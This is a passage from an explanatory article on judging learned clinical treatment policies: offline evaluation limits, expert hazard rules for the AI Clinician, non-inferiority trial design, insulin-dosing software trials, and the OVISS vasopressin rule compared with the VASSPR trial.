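The lower limit holds because no outcome is worse than death, and the upper limit is the result if every patient survived after a first rare treatment. The upper limit falls to J_mean under the "no hidden benefit" assumption that giving a rare treatment once and then following the policy is on average no better than giving the well-recorded treatments. All these limits rely on the benchmark's figures for the well-recorded treatments being exact.

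| Policy | Terminate rule | Mean rule | Upper limit without the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only well-recorded treatments | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| BCQ, a standard offline algorithm | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Clinicians | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random treatment | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

One policy certainly beats another if its lower limit is above the other's upper limit. Alif and colleagues applied this test to 50 policies on each of 50 simulated datasets. Among pairs in which at least one policy used rarely recorded treatments, they could certify 46.3% of comparisons if they assumed those treatments had no hidden benefit, but only 6.6% without that assumption. Allowing rare treatments a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit cut the 46.3% to 24.9%. For BCQ, a tenth would mean just 0.4 percentage points of extra survival.

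They also compared 19 policies chosen in advance. With the assumption, 11 were certain to beat the clinicians. Without it, none was, because even the best policy's 0.875 is below the 0.892 that the clinicians might achieve. None was certain to beat random treatment either.

The clinicians' range of 0.416 to 0.892 reflects the benchmark more than the original records. The hospital recorded whether patients lived or died after the clinicians' rare choices, so an analyst with the records could count the survivors and replace most of that range with a single figure. A new policy that uses rare treatments has no such record. The clinicians' range does show that 47.6% of patients under their policy get at least one rare treatment.

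The mean rule also hides the benefit of avoiding rarely recorded treatments. For any policy that uses them, there is another that uses only common treatments and scores exactly the same. A method such as SPIBB therefore can't raise its score by avoiding rarely recorded treatments, however dangerous they may be in reality.

To check the theory, Alif and colleagues built similar benchmarks from a sepsis simulator in which they knew the true effect of every treatment. When they used exact figures for the well-recorded treatments, all 152,237 certified comparisons were right, including 41,907 that relied on the assumption of no hidden benefit. In a separate set of artificial problems, they deliberately made rare treatments better than common ones, and 2,342 of the 3,459 comparisons that needed this assumption were wrong.

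Real benchmarks have to estimate even the well-recorded treatments, and this mattered more. With estimated figures, 10.6% of certified comparisons in the sepsis simulator were wrong. In one setting with 2,000 simulated patients, SPIBB and four other cautious methods looked better than a competing algorithm on the benchmark but were actually worse. When Alif and colleagues allowed for estimation error with strict 95% confidence sets, the intervals covered at least 94% of the possible range, too wide to certify any comparison. Leaving diabetes out of the patient state made 43.7% of certified comparisons wrong. More records would reduce the estimation error but would not correct the error from omitting diabetes.

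### Limits written by experts

A hospital can ask clinicians which decisions a policy should never make, instead of deriving limits from data. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards, which cover giving too little or too much of each drug. They also counted how often clinicians in MIMIC-III had made these decisions. Pressures in the table are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

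| Hazard | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Clinicians' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| B | Mean blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean blood pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
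| D | Mean blood pressure 75 or more, central venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

Clinicians made at least one of the four hazardous choices at 21,489 of 984,269 data points. The original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079. It did better than the clinicians on three hazards, and on hazard C the difference was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which reduced the number to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians' total. A penalty only makes hazardous choices less likely, whereas removing the four options from the software would have reduced the number to zero.

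Festor and colleagues report that the penalty hardly affected performance, since the policy's estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90, while the clinicians' value was 0. But on the AI Clinician's original scale survival scores 100, so 99.5 would mean that almost nobody dies. An evaluation that produces such an implausible estimate can't show how much the penalty reduced performance. The researchers also didn't measure what happened to patients after hazardous decisions, so the study shows that the policy broke the experts' rules less often but not that it would save lives.

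Expert limits and statistical limits can contradict each other. Clinicians left very low blood pressure practically untreated more than half the time, so hazard A would appear in thousands of records and pass a count threshold as a well-supported choice. Some of those decisions were probably mistakes, but others may have been deliberate, because the patients were relatively well or were dying and no longer having active treatment. An expert rule prevents the mistakes but may also forbid a reasonable exception. It needs no outcome data, so it is useful where nobody has tried a treatment. However, a policy can avoid all four hazards and still choose worse doses than the clinicians.

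Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, combine the two kinds of limit. Their sepsis policy must stay close to combinations of patient state and treatment found in the records and keep measures of physiological risk below set levels. The second limit applies to an average over patients and time, so an individual patient can still exceed it. The paper reports a 78% reduction in estimated mortality compared with clinicians' decisions. No sepsis treatment has come near such an effect, and neither limit corrects for unmeasured confounding, so there is more reason to doubt the estimate than to treat it as a forecast for patients.

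## Non-inferiority trials: showing that a policy is not much worse

Estimates from old records are predictions, however cautious the method. To find out whether a learned policy works, researchers have to randomise patients between care guided by the policy and standard care, meaning whatever the trial's control arm receives. The clearest result would be that patients do better under the policy. Many developers aim for a weaker result, which Fleming (2007) describes as ruling out that the new treatment is "unacceptably worse" than the standard one. Software that sets insulin doses almost as well as a senior specialist, for example, could still help a hospital with no specialist on duty. But this result does not certify a patient state, because certification requires proof of benefit. A badly run trial is also more likely than a good one to miss that a policy is worse.

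### One interval, three conclusions

Suppose the outcome is death, and let D be mortality under the policy minus mortality under standard care, in percentage points. A positive D means more deaths under the policy. Before the trial, its designers choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in mortality they will accept, say 5 points. Afterwards they calculate a 95% confidence interval for D. The policy is superior if the whole interval lies below 0, non-inferior if it lies below 5, and equivalent if it lies between −5 and 5.

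| 95% interval for D | Superior | Non-inferior | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 to −1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| −6 to 2 | No | Yes | No |
| −3 to 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 to 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −2 to 8 | No | No | No |

An interval of 1 to 4 means between 1 and 4 extra deaths per 100 patients, yet the policy still counts as non-inferior. The US Food and Drug Administration's current guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), describes the same case. An interval of −2 to 8 is inconclusive. It is compatible with 8 extra deaths per 100, so it does not show that the two treatments are equally good, though people sometimes read it that way.

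If D is really 5, the whole interval will fall below 5 by chance in 2.5% of trials. This one-sided error rate holds only if the designers fix the margin in advance. Sponsors sometimes try to turn a failing superiority trial into a non-inferiority trial. The European Medicines Agency says this is rarely acceptable, partly because the sponsors could choose a margin that fits the results (*Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*, 2025 draft, open for comment until May 2026). Designers may instead plan to test non-inferiority first and then superiority.

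### Where the margin comes from

Both agencies wrote mainly for makers of new drugs who can't ethically use a placebo because an effective drug already exists. Their trials compare the new drug with the old one, and readers have to infer that the new one would have beaten a placebo. The FDA calls the old drug's whole effect over placebo M1. A new drug that is worse than the old one by less than M1 must still have some effect. Designers normally choose a smaller margin, M2, because few doctors would accept a drug that kept only a small part of the old one's benefit.

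The FDA illustrates the usual fixed-margin method with reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. In pooled placebo-controlled trials, the older drug streptokinase had lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. The FDA used the more cautious 2.1 as M1. It wanted any new drug to keep at least half of that benefit, so it set M2 at 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out a mortality increase that large relative to streptokinase, and the FDA approved the drug.

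The EMA's draft uses the same arithmetic. If the 95% interval for the old treatment's effect is 10 to 16, a margin of 4 preserves at least (10 − 4)/10, or 60%, of the effect. This fixed-margin method is somewhat cautious because using separate 95% intervals for the old and new trials amounts to adding the standard errors of the two estimates. The alternative "synthesis" method takes the square root of the sum of their squares. With standard errors of 3 and 4, this gives 5 instead of 7.

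This procedure rarely works for learned policies, because nobody has compared clinicians' judgement with a placebo. No ethics committee would let researchers withhold vasopressors from patients in septic shock to measure how much good the doctors' usual doses do. Without M1, designers can't set the margin as a fraction of it. A trial can still test whether the policy comes acceptably close to the clinicians, which the EMA calls relative efficacy. The EMA wants a clinical justification for the margin in this case, and it does not accept a fraction of M1 as one. Designers should explain what the loss that the margin allows would mean for patients. If no feasible trial could rule out a loss that matters, they should say so instead of picking a margin they can meet.

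A margin of 5 percentage points in mortality means accepting up to 5 extra deaths in every 100 patients, so the policy would have to offer a great deal in return. It may save clinicians' time, but the FDA and the EMA treat such advantages differently. The FDA allows a wider margin for a product with an important advantage over existing treatments. The EMA's draft says that trial designers shouldn't widen the margin for an advantage they only expect, and should demonstrate it in the trial. The EMA's position suits software better, because the time software saves depends on how clinicians use it.

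### Trials that could not have found a difference

A superiority trial that finds a difference between treatments has shown that it could detect one. A non-inferiority trial must also be able to detect a difference, an ability regulators call assay sensitivity, but finding no difference can't demonstrate it. The FDA points out that two drugs may give similar results because both worked or because neither did.

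The arms of a trial look more alike when patients skip their drugs, doctors enrol people who don't have the disease, or staff record outcomes badly. These faults tend to hide a real benefit in a superiority trial, so the sponsor has good reason to prevent them, but they can help the sponsor of a non-inferiority trial succeed. The EMA notes that proof of superiority within the same trial doesn't depend on assay sensitivity or on any assumption about earlier trials. This is a strong reason to require proof of benefit before changing care, even though non-inferiority is often easier to show.

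The margin also relies on constancy, the assumption that the old treatment works as well in the new trial as it did in the trials that supplied the margin. This assumption can fail. For example, as care for heart attacks improved, fewer patients died on placebo, so streptokinase could no longer be expected to save 2.1 lives per 100 patients. The FDA therefore switched to ratios for later drugs. For tenecteplase, it estimated that the comparison drug, alteplase, reduced the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the risk on placebo. To keep half of that reduction, the risk on tenecteplase could be at most 0.89 times the risk on placebo, or 0.89/0.78 = 1.14 times the risk on alteplase. In the trial, the upper limit for the ratio to alteplase was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug.

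The same choice arises when the new treatment is a learned policy. At 30% mortality, a margin of 5 percentage points allows a sixth more deaths. If mortality in the participating hospitals turns out to be 15%, the same margin allows a third more deaths.

### Early goal-directed therapy

In sepsis, the effect of one treatment did not stay constant. In 2001, Emanuel Rivers and colleagues reported a trial of early goal-directed therapy in 263 patients at an emergency department in Detroit. For the first six hours, staff gave fluid to reach a target central venous pressure and vasopressors to reach a target blood pressure. If the blood returning to the heart was still less than 70% saturated with oxygen, they gave transfusions and then a drug to strengthen the heartbeat. The protocol spread widely after Rivers and colleagues reported a large fall in mortality, and three bigger trials tested it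 again about a decade later.

| Trial | Patients | Mortality with the protocol | Mortality with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers and colleagues, 2001 (one US hospital) | 263 | 30.5% in hospital | 46.5% in hospital |
| ProCESS, 2014 (United States) | 1,341 | 21.0% in hospital by 60 days | 18.9% in hospital by 60 days |
| ARISE, 2014 (mainly Australia and New Zealand) | 1,600 | 18.6% at 90 days | 18.8% at 90 days |
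| ProMISe, 2015 (England) | 1,260 | 29.5% at 90 days | 29.2% at 90 days |

(ProCESS also had a third arm, with a simpler protocol, in which mortality was 18.2%.)

Usual care had improved by the time of the later trials. Clinicians looked for sepsis sooner and gave antibiotics and fluid promptly, often before the patient entered the trial. In the 2001 trial, oxygen saturation in the blood returning to the heart averaged about 49% at the start. In the later trials it averaged 70% or slightly more, so a typical patient had already reached the protocol's last target. Hospitals had probably adopted the most useful parts of the protocol, partly because of the 2001 trial. Chance may also have exaggerated the original benefit, which was measured in a few hundred patients at one hospital. The later trials can't show how much each explanation contributed.

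Suppose that in 2014 a developer had tested a learned policy against early goal-directed therapy, with a margin taken from the 2001 trial. The 95% interval for the 16-point benefit runs from about 4 to 28 points, so M1 would have been about 4 points. By 2014 the protocol had no detectable advantage over usual care. A policy 3 points worse than the protocol would have been about 3 points worse than usual care, yet it would have counted as effective in a large enough trial. The FDA suggests a 99% interval when the evidence comes from a single trial. That would have cut M1 to less than 1 point, a safer margin but one that would have required an enormous trial.

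The improvement in usual care may also have erased some of the AI Clinician's estimated advantage over the doctors in its older records.

### Small losses that add up

Non-inferiority trials can also let care get worse in small steps, which statisticians call biocreep. Suppose a hospital's learned policy starts with 30% mortality, the same as its clinicians. The developer retrains it every year and tests each version against the one before, with a margin of 5 percentage points and 1,765 patients in each arm. A version whose true mortality is 1 point higher than its predecessor's passes such a trial about 73% of the time. Five of these updates would raise mortality to 35%, and the chance that all five would pass at the first attempt is about one in five.

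Each trial's conclusion would be correct, because no version is 5 points worse than the last. The developer could prevent the decline by testing every version against the original standard of care, or by subtracting earlier losses from the margin. Testing against the original gets harder once years of using the software have changed how clinicians treat patients.

### When clinicians ignore the advice

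In a trial of a learned policy, doctors usually decide whether to follow each recommendation. A patient whose doctor ignores the advice gets much the same care as a patient in the control arm. Suppose a policy raises mortality from 30% to 36% when doctors follow it, which exceeds a 5-point margin, and they follow it for a random share of patients. With 1,765 patients in each arm, the trial becomes much more likely to wrongly approve the policy as that share falls.

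| Patients whose doctors follow the policy | Mortality in the policy arm | Difference from control | Chance of declaring non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36% | 6 points | 0.5% |
| 50% | 33% | 3 points | 25% |
| 25% | 31.5% | 1.5 points | 61% |
| None | 30% | 0 | 90% |

Harmful software is therefore most likely to pass if nobody uses it.

The arms also become more alike if clinicians apply the policy in both. A doctor who sees the software's doses every morning may start prescribing the same way for control patients. If 80% of the policy arm and 40% of the control arm get the treatment the policy recommends, the difference shrinks to (0.8 − 0.4) × 6 = 2.4 points. The harmful policy then has a 37% chance of passing. Researchers can reduce this problem by randomising whole wards or hospitals, but they will need more patients.

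Even if doctors follow every recommendation, the two arms may get nearly the same treatment, because a policy learned from doctors' records will often recommend what they would have done anyway. If the policy disagrees with doctors about 20% of patients and raises mortality by 10 percentage points in that group, mortality differs by only 2 points between the arms. To study the patients whose care the policy changes, researchers could ask doctors to record their intended treatment before randomisation, then compare the arms among patients for whom the policy disagreed with that treatment.

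### Whom to count

An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone by the arm they were randomly assigned to, whatever treatment they got. A per-protocol analysis keeps only the patients who were treated as planned. In superiority trials, researchers prefer intention to treat because it preserves the randomisation, and any dilution of the difference between arms makes superiority harder to show. In non-inferiority trials, a per-protocol analysis can be much worse than intention to treat, although it may look safer because dilution makes non-inferiority easier to show.

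Suppose each arm has 800 stable patients, of whom 20% die under standard care, and 200 unstable patients, of whom 70% die, so overall mortality under standard care is 30%. Following the policy raises every patient's risk of death by 6 percentage points, but doctors follow it for only 60% of stable patients and 10% of unstable ones. Of the 480 stable and 20 unstable patients treated as the policy advises, about 125 and 15 die, which is 28%. Among the other 500 patients in the policy arm, 190 die.

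In the intention-to-treat analysis, mortality is 33% with the policy and 30% with standard care, so the policy looks 3 points worse. In the per-protocol analysis, the figures are 28% and 30%, so it looks 2 points better. The policy is actually 6 points worse. The per-protocol analysis excludes patients whose doctors overrode the advice, which removes most of the sickest people from the policy arm and none from the other. This introduces into a randomised trial the same confounding that makes hospital records misleading.

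Regulators have moved away from relying on per-protocol analyses. Slides by Lynggaard (2024) quote an international guideline which says that such an analysis may not answer any relevant question. The EMA's draft advises against using per-protocol analyses by default and says that analysts should normally include everyone who was randomised. But it also says that they shouldn't simply count outcomes as usual when patients switch from the new treatment to the comparator, which is what happens when a doctor overrides a learned policy.

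One way to handle overrides is to divide the intention-to-treat difference by the difference in how often the two arms followed the policy. In the example, 3/0.5 gives the correct 6 points. This method assumes that the advice has no effect on patients whose doctors ignore it. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the standard error, so the trial needs about four times as many patients for the same precision.

The undivided figure of 3 points is still useful because it estimates the loss from installing the software at a hospital whose doctors would use it as the trial's doctors did. But if the hospital's doctors later came to trust the software and followed all of its advice, the loss would double. A trial report therefore needs to state how often doctors followed the advice and for which patients.

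### How many patients a trial needs

Let p₁ be mortality under standard care, p₂ mortality under the policy and M the margin. With a one-sided error rate of 2.5% and a 90% chance of success, the number of patients needed in each arm is about

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (M − (p₂ − p₁))².

If mortality is 30% in both arms and the margin is 5 points, the trial needs about 1,765 patients per arm. Halving the margin quadruples this to about 7,060. If mortality under the policy is actually 1 point higher, a trial with the 5-point margin needs about 2,780 patients per arm, because the true difference is only 4 points from the margin.

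A trial of that size can easily show non-inferiority for a policy that harms some patients. Suppose the extra point of mortality comes from a 10-point rise in a tenth of patients, with no change in the rest. The trial still has a 90% chance of showing non-inferiority. To rule out such harm, researchers would have to test each patient state separately, with 1,765 patients per arm for each state. Ten states would take 35,300 patients, and the AI Clinician's 750 states would take more than 2.6 million. Even if the policy were exactly as good as standard care in all ten states, there would be only a 35% chance that all ten tests succeeded.

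Restricting the policy makes a superiority trial far smaller. Suppose the policy lowers mortality from 30% to 25% in a fifth of patients and changes nothing for the others. The gain over all patients is then 1 point, and by the same formula with M set to zero, detecting it takes about 43,700 patients per arm. If researchers randomise only the fifth who benefit, which regulators call an enrichment design, they need about 1,670 per arm. They would have to screen about 16,700 patients to find them, but this is still much less work than randomising 87,400.

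The reduction in sample size depends on identifying the patients who benefit. If only half of the enrolled patients belong to that group, the average gain falls to 2.5 points and the trial needs about 6,900 patients per arm. That is more than four times as many as with perfect selection, though less than a sixth of the number needed for a trial in everyone.

### Trials of insulin dosing

Researchers have run several non-inferiority trials of software that recommends insulin doses. Insulin suits this kind of trial because doses need frequent adjustment and a sensor can measure their effect on glucose within days. The usual outcome measure is time in range, the percentage of time that a patient's glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

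Nimri and colleagues published one of the first such trials in 2020. It included 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes, according to *Nature Medicine publishes results reporting equal clinical outcome* (2020), a press release from the NextDREAM Consortium research group. For six months, either the DreaMed Advisor software or specialist physicians adjusted the participants' insulin pumps every three weeks. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* reports that glucose was in the target range 50.2% of the time with the software and 51.6% with the physicians.

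The consortium reports non-inferiority with a p-value below one in 10 million, but its press release doesn't give the margin. A p-value that small can come from a precise result or a generous margin, so it doesn't alone show how large a loss the trial ruled out. Assay sensitivity is also in some doubt, because the physicians' adjustments may have had little effect, and matching them would then be weak evidence that the software works. In the physicians' arm, HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous months, fell by 0.19 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 0.49 to a rise of 0.11. It fell by 0.32 points with the software, but the difference of 0.13 between the arms is well within what chance could produce.

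*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomised 149 people with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals. For five days, either software or senior endocrinologists set their insulin doses. Doctors reviewed every software recommendation before the patient got the insulin. The stated non-inferiority margin was 6 percentage points of time in range, or about 86 minutes a day.

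Time in range was 76.4% with the software and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points in the software's favour, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The lower end of the interval corresponds to a loss of about 39 minutes a day in range, well inside the margin. The interval includes zero, so the trial did not show that the software was better. The trial also measured glucose for only five days, which is too short to show any effect on the complications of diabetes.

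Doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations, so ignored advice can't explain this result. A per-protocol analysis of 68 patients in each arm agreed with the main analysis. But patients in the two arms may have received similar treatment. Those in the software arm got less insulin, but the difference was no longer significant after Ying and colleagues adjusted for starting doses. Doctors may have adopted so many recommendations partly because the software recommended what they would have prescribed anyway. If so, the software would still be useful to a hospital that wants to match its endocrinologists, but the trial would not show what happens when the software and an endocrinologist disagree.

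*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes 16 hospital patients whose doctors adopted 90.2% of a learned policy's recommendations over five days. All the patients received the policy, so the trial could show only that it was workable. *A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (2024) reports non-inferiority to physicians' care for mealtime doses in type 2 diabetes. Physicians supervised the software in this trial, as they did in the trial by Ying and colleagues, so neither tested how software would perform on its own.

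*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed seven randomised trials, including that of Ying and colleagues. In one trial, people with type 1 diabetes accepted 78.7% of the mealtime doses from a learning calculator and 93.5% of those from an ordinary one. Time in range hardly differed between the two. The learning calculator may have been no better, or people may have changed its doses too often for any benefit to appear. In a non-inferiority trial, the same result could have counted as a success.

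Another trial in the review compared a voice assistant with ordinary outpatient care. The assistant applied rules that clinicians had approved, and 81.3% of its users brought their glucose under control, compared with 25.0% of patients in ordinary care. It changed doses an average of 7.3 times over eight weeks, while ordinary care changed them 1.6 times. Simple rules applied regularly can thus do much better than a standard of care in which doses seldom change, but matching senior endocrinologists who adjust doses every day is a harder test.

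Software that learns can also pass a superiority trial. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* reports a trial in which 84 adults with type 1 diabetes used either weekly recommendations from an algorithm or a non-adaptive calculator. After 12 weeks, HbA1c was 0.40 percentage points lower with the algorithm (95% interval 0.05 to 0.75). The trial did not require a non-inferiority margin or the assumption that the calculator worked.

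The evidence for hospital patients covers a narrow group. Ying and colleagues screened 305 people and excluded those with acute complications of diabetes, severe heart, liver or kidney disease, severe infection, or surgery during the stay. They also note that their trial did not address patients on corticosteroids or those whose glucose had risen because of acute illness. Insulin needs can change fastest in these patients, and a hospital relying on this trial would have to leave their doses to its doctors.

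## What randomised trials showed about two learned rules in intensive care

The insulin trials tested the software that made the recommendations. The evidence for two learned rules in intensive care is less direct, because large randomised trials have compared the treatments the rules choose between without using the rules. One rule, learned from hospital records, is for deciding when to give patients in septic shock a second blood-pressure drug. The other, learned from a randomised trial, predicts whether a ventilated patient will do better with more oxygen or less.

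### When to add vasopressin

In septic shock, sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors give norepinephrine first, and if the pressure stays low they can add vasopressin, a hormone that narrows the blood vessels. International guidelines suggest adding it but set no firm threshold for when to start. Some doctors wait until the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min, the unit for doses below unless stated otherwise).

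Two well-known trials found that vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, but neither found that it saves lives overall. The first, VASST, randomised 778 patients. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that in less severe shock, where patients needed under 15 µg of norepinephrine a minute (0.2 µg/kg/min for someone who weighs 75 kg), 26.5% died within 28 days with vasopressin and 35.7% with norepinephrine alone. The contrast with the sicker patients may be due to chance (p = 0.10 for the difference between the two groups). VASST also provides little evidence about starting vasopressin early, because patients waited an average of 11.9 hours between qualifying and getting it, according to NEJM Clinician.

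*Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the second trial, VANISH, started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.16. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled estimate from trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, in which the risk of death with these drugs was 0.95 times the risk without them (95% interval 0.87 to 1.04).

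### The OVISS rule

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), used reinforcement learning to look for a better time to start vasopressin. The study trained a model on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. For each hour up to five days after shock began, the model outputs whether to start vasopressin. It does not set the dose or the stopping time.

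The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, lists the points that made up the reward. A patient lost 20 points for dying and gained 1 for each hour survived, 3 for an improvement in SOFA (a score of organ failure), and 1 each for a fall in lactate, a fall in the norepinephrine dose and a rise in low blood pressure to the target. Ignoring a slight discount for later hours, the points for survival and death alone give the same total to a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours and one who dies there after 44.

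These points favour vasopressin even if it saves no lives. The drug raises blood pressure and lets doctors cut the norepinephrine dose, and both effects earn points directly. The standard SOFA score also counts vasopressor doses, so the same cut can earn another three points. Murray and colleagues warn that small rewards like these can add up over many hours and outweigh the penalty for death.

| In the 10,217 external patients | Clinicians | Learned rule |
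|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Middle half of those doses | 0.17 to 0.69 | 0.08 to 0.45 |
| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |

The two columns describe different patients, because the rule recommends vasopressin for thousands of patients whom the clinicians never gave it. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 338 received it at the hour the rule recommended.

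The rule scored 31 reward points more than the clinicians by weighted importance sampling (95% interval 15 to 52). The researchers also compared deaths by whether each hour's decision had matched the rule, adjusting for recorded differences between patients by weighting. The odds of death were 0.81 times as high when care matched (0.73 to 0.91). If mortality would otherwise be 40%, that is about 5 fewer deaths per 100 patients, a much larger effect than the trials of vasopressin suggest.

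### How well the checks rule out confounding

Kalimouttou and colleagues give an E-value of 1.46 for the mortality result. To get it, one takes the square root of the odds ratio as an approximate risk ratio, because deaths were common, and inverts the result:

R = 1/√0.81 = 1.11

E = R + √(R × (R − 1)) = 1.46

An unrecorded factor could therefore explain the whole association if it made patients 1.46 times as likely to get care that matched the rule and reduced their risk of death by the same ratio. (The paper describes a factor that raises both adherence and mortality, but that would hide a benefit instead of creating one.) The same calculation for the upper confidence limit of 0.91 gives 1.27, so a weaker factor could make the result non-significant. The model had no data on the source of the infection or on how soon doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess,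 and either could plausibly be that strong.

The researchers also ran two falsification tests, which look for associations that should not exist. In the first, they checked whether patients whose care matched the rule were more likely to die in odd-numbered hours than in even-numbered ones, and found no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). This test could not have detected confounding by severity, because the sickest patients aren't more likely to die in odd-numbered hours either. In the second, they replaced the learned rule with a fixed one, to start vasopressin two hours after shock began, and found no association with mortality (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). The analysis evidently doesn't make every rule appear beneficial, though a confounder can affect the result for one rule and not for another.

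The main result also depended on how the data were analysed. When the researchers adjusted for differences between hospitals and intensive-care units in one of the datasets, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval up to 1.01. The results were no longer significant with two-hour blocks or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. The learned rule beat three simple rules, but those started vasopressin late, for instance only once the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7. Murray and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.25 as a fairer comparison.

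Much simpler rules can produce an association of the same kind. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. The reported percentages imply that about 63 of the 98 patients in the first group never needed that much norepinephrine, so they counted as treated correctly because they were less ill. The association persisted after adjustment for recorded severity, but de Nadal does not claim that the protocol caused the difference.

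### What VASSPR tested

In October 2026, *JAMA* published the results of VASSPR, a randomised trial of when to start vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Each of 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated monthly between two thresholds, starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. The computer system offered an order with the current threshold filled in, and nurses started the drug when a patient reached it. Doctors could choose another threshold or give no vasopressin.

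If doctors kept to the thresholds, care differed as follows.

| Highest norepinephrine dose the patient reached | Lower-threshold months | Higher-threshold months |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | No vasopressin | No vasopressin |
| 0.1 to just under 0.4 | Vasopressin from 0.1 | No vasopressin |
| 0.4 or more | Vasopressin from 0.1 | Vasopressin from 0.4 |

Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reports that the trial included 3,959 adults and found no significant difference in survival. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the early start. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports that the other outcomes did not improve either.

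VASSPR could have missed a modest benefit. Peltan and colleagues planned to enrol 2,050 patients, which would have given an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. They expected about 30% of patients never to reach a dose of 0.1, so mortality among the rest would have had to fall by 7.7 points to produce that 5.4-point difference. With 3,959 patients and the same assumptions, the detectable difference shrinks to about 3.9 points overall, or 5.5 points among patients whose care could change. An effect as large as the one in OVISS is near that limit. A relative risk of 0.95, as in the pooled trials, would lower mortality by less than 2 points, which VASSPR would probably have missed.

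VASSPR was a superiority trial, so its failure to find a difference does not by itself establish Peltan's conclusion that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse.

### What VASSPR means for OVISS

VASSPR is evidence against the simplest lesson from OVISS, that hospitals should give vasopressin to more patients and at lower norepinephrine doses. Clinicians in the OVISS records started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.37, close to VASSPR's higher threshold, and starting at 0.1 instead brought no detectable benefit in VASSPR. In OVISS, the odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support were 0.47 times as high when care matched the rule. An effect of that size should have shown up in VASSPR, whose main secondary outcome was days alive without such support.

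VASSPR did not test whether the OVISS model can pick the right moment for each patient. The model starts some patients early and others late. A quarter of its starts were at a norepinephrine dose of 0.08 or less, below VASSPR's lower threshold, and another quarter were at 0.45 or more, above the higher one. If an early start saved 4 in every 100 patients in one half of the population and killed 4 in every 100 in the other half, VASSPR would find no difference between its thresholds, yet a rule that identified the two halves perfectly would save 2 more patients per 100 than either threshold. VASSPR doesn't rule out such a benefit from individual timing, and OVISS offers only observational evidence for it.

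In OVISS's data, starting vasopressin in everyone after two hours had no apparent benefit, as with the early start in VASSPR. The learned rule treats 87% of patients, at a median of four hours, so its advantage over that fixed rule would have to come from choosing the right hour and leaving out the right patients, though confounding could produce the same apparent advantage.

VASSPR's records could help separate these explanations. Patients should receive the same treatment under both thresholds until their norepinephrine dose reaches 0.1. An analyst could run the OVISS model at that point and divide patients by whether it recommends starting vasopressin or waiting. If the model works, the lower threshold should reduce mortality in the first group and have no effect or do some harm in the second. Randomisation would protect both comparisons from confounding, provided that knowing the month's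 threshold did not change how doctors adjusted norepinephrine. Peltan and colleagues say researchers may request the data. Their planned subgroups include age, sex and source of infection, but not norepinephrine dose.

### Who might benefit from vasopressin

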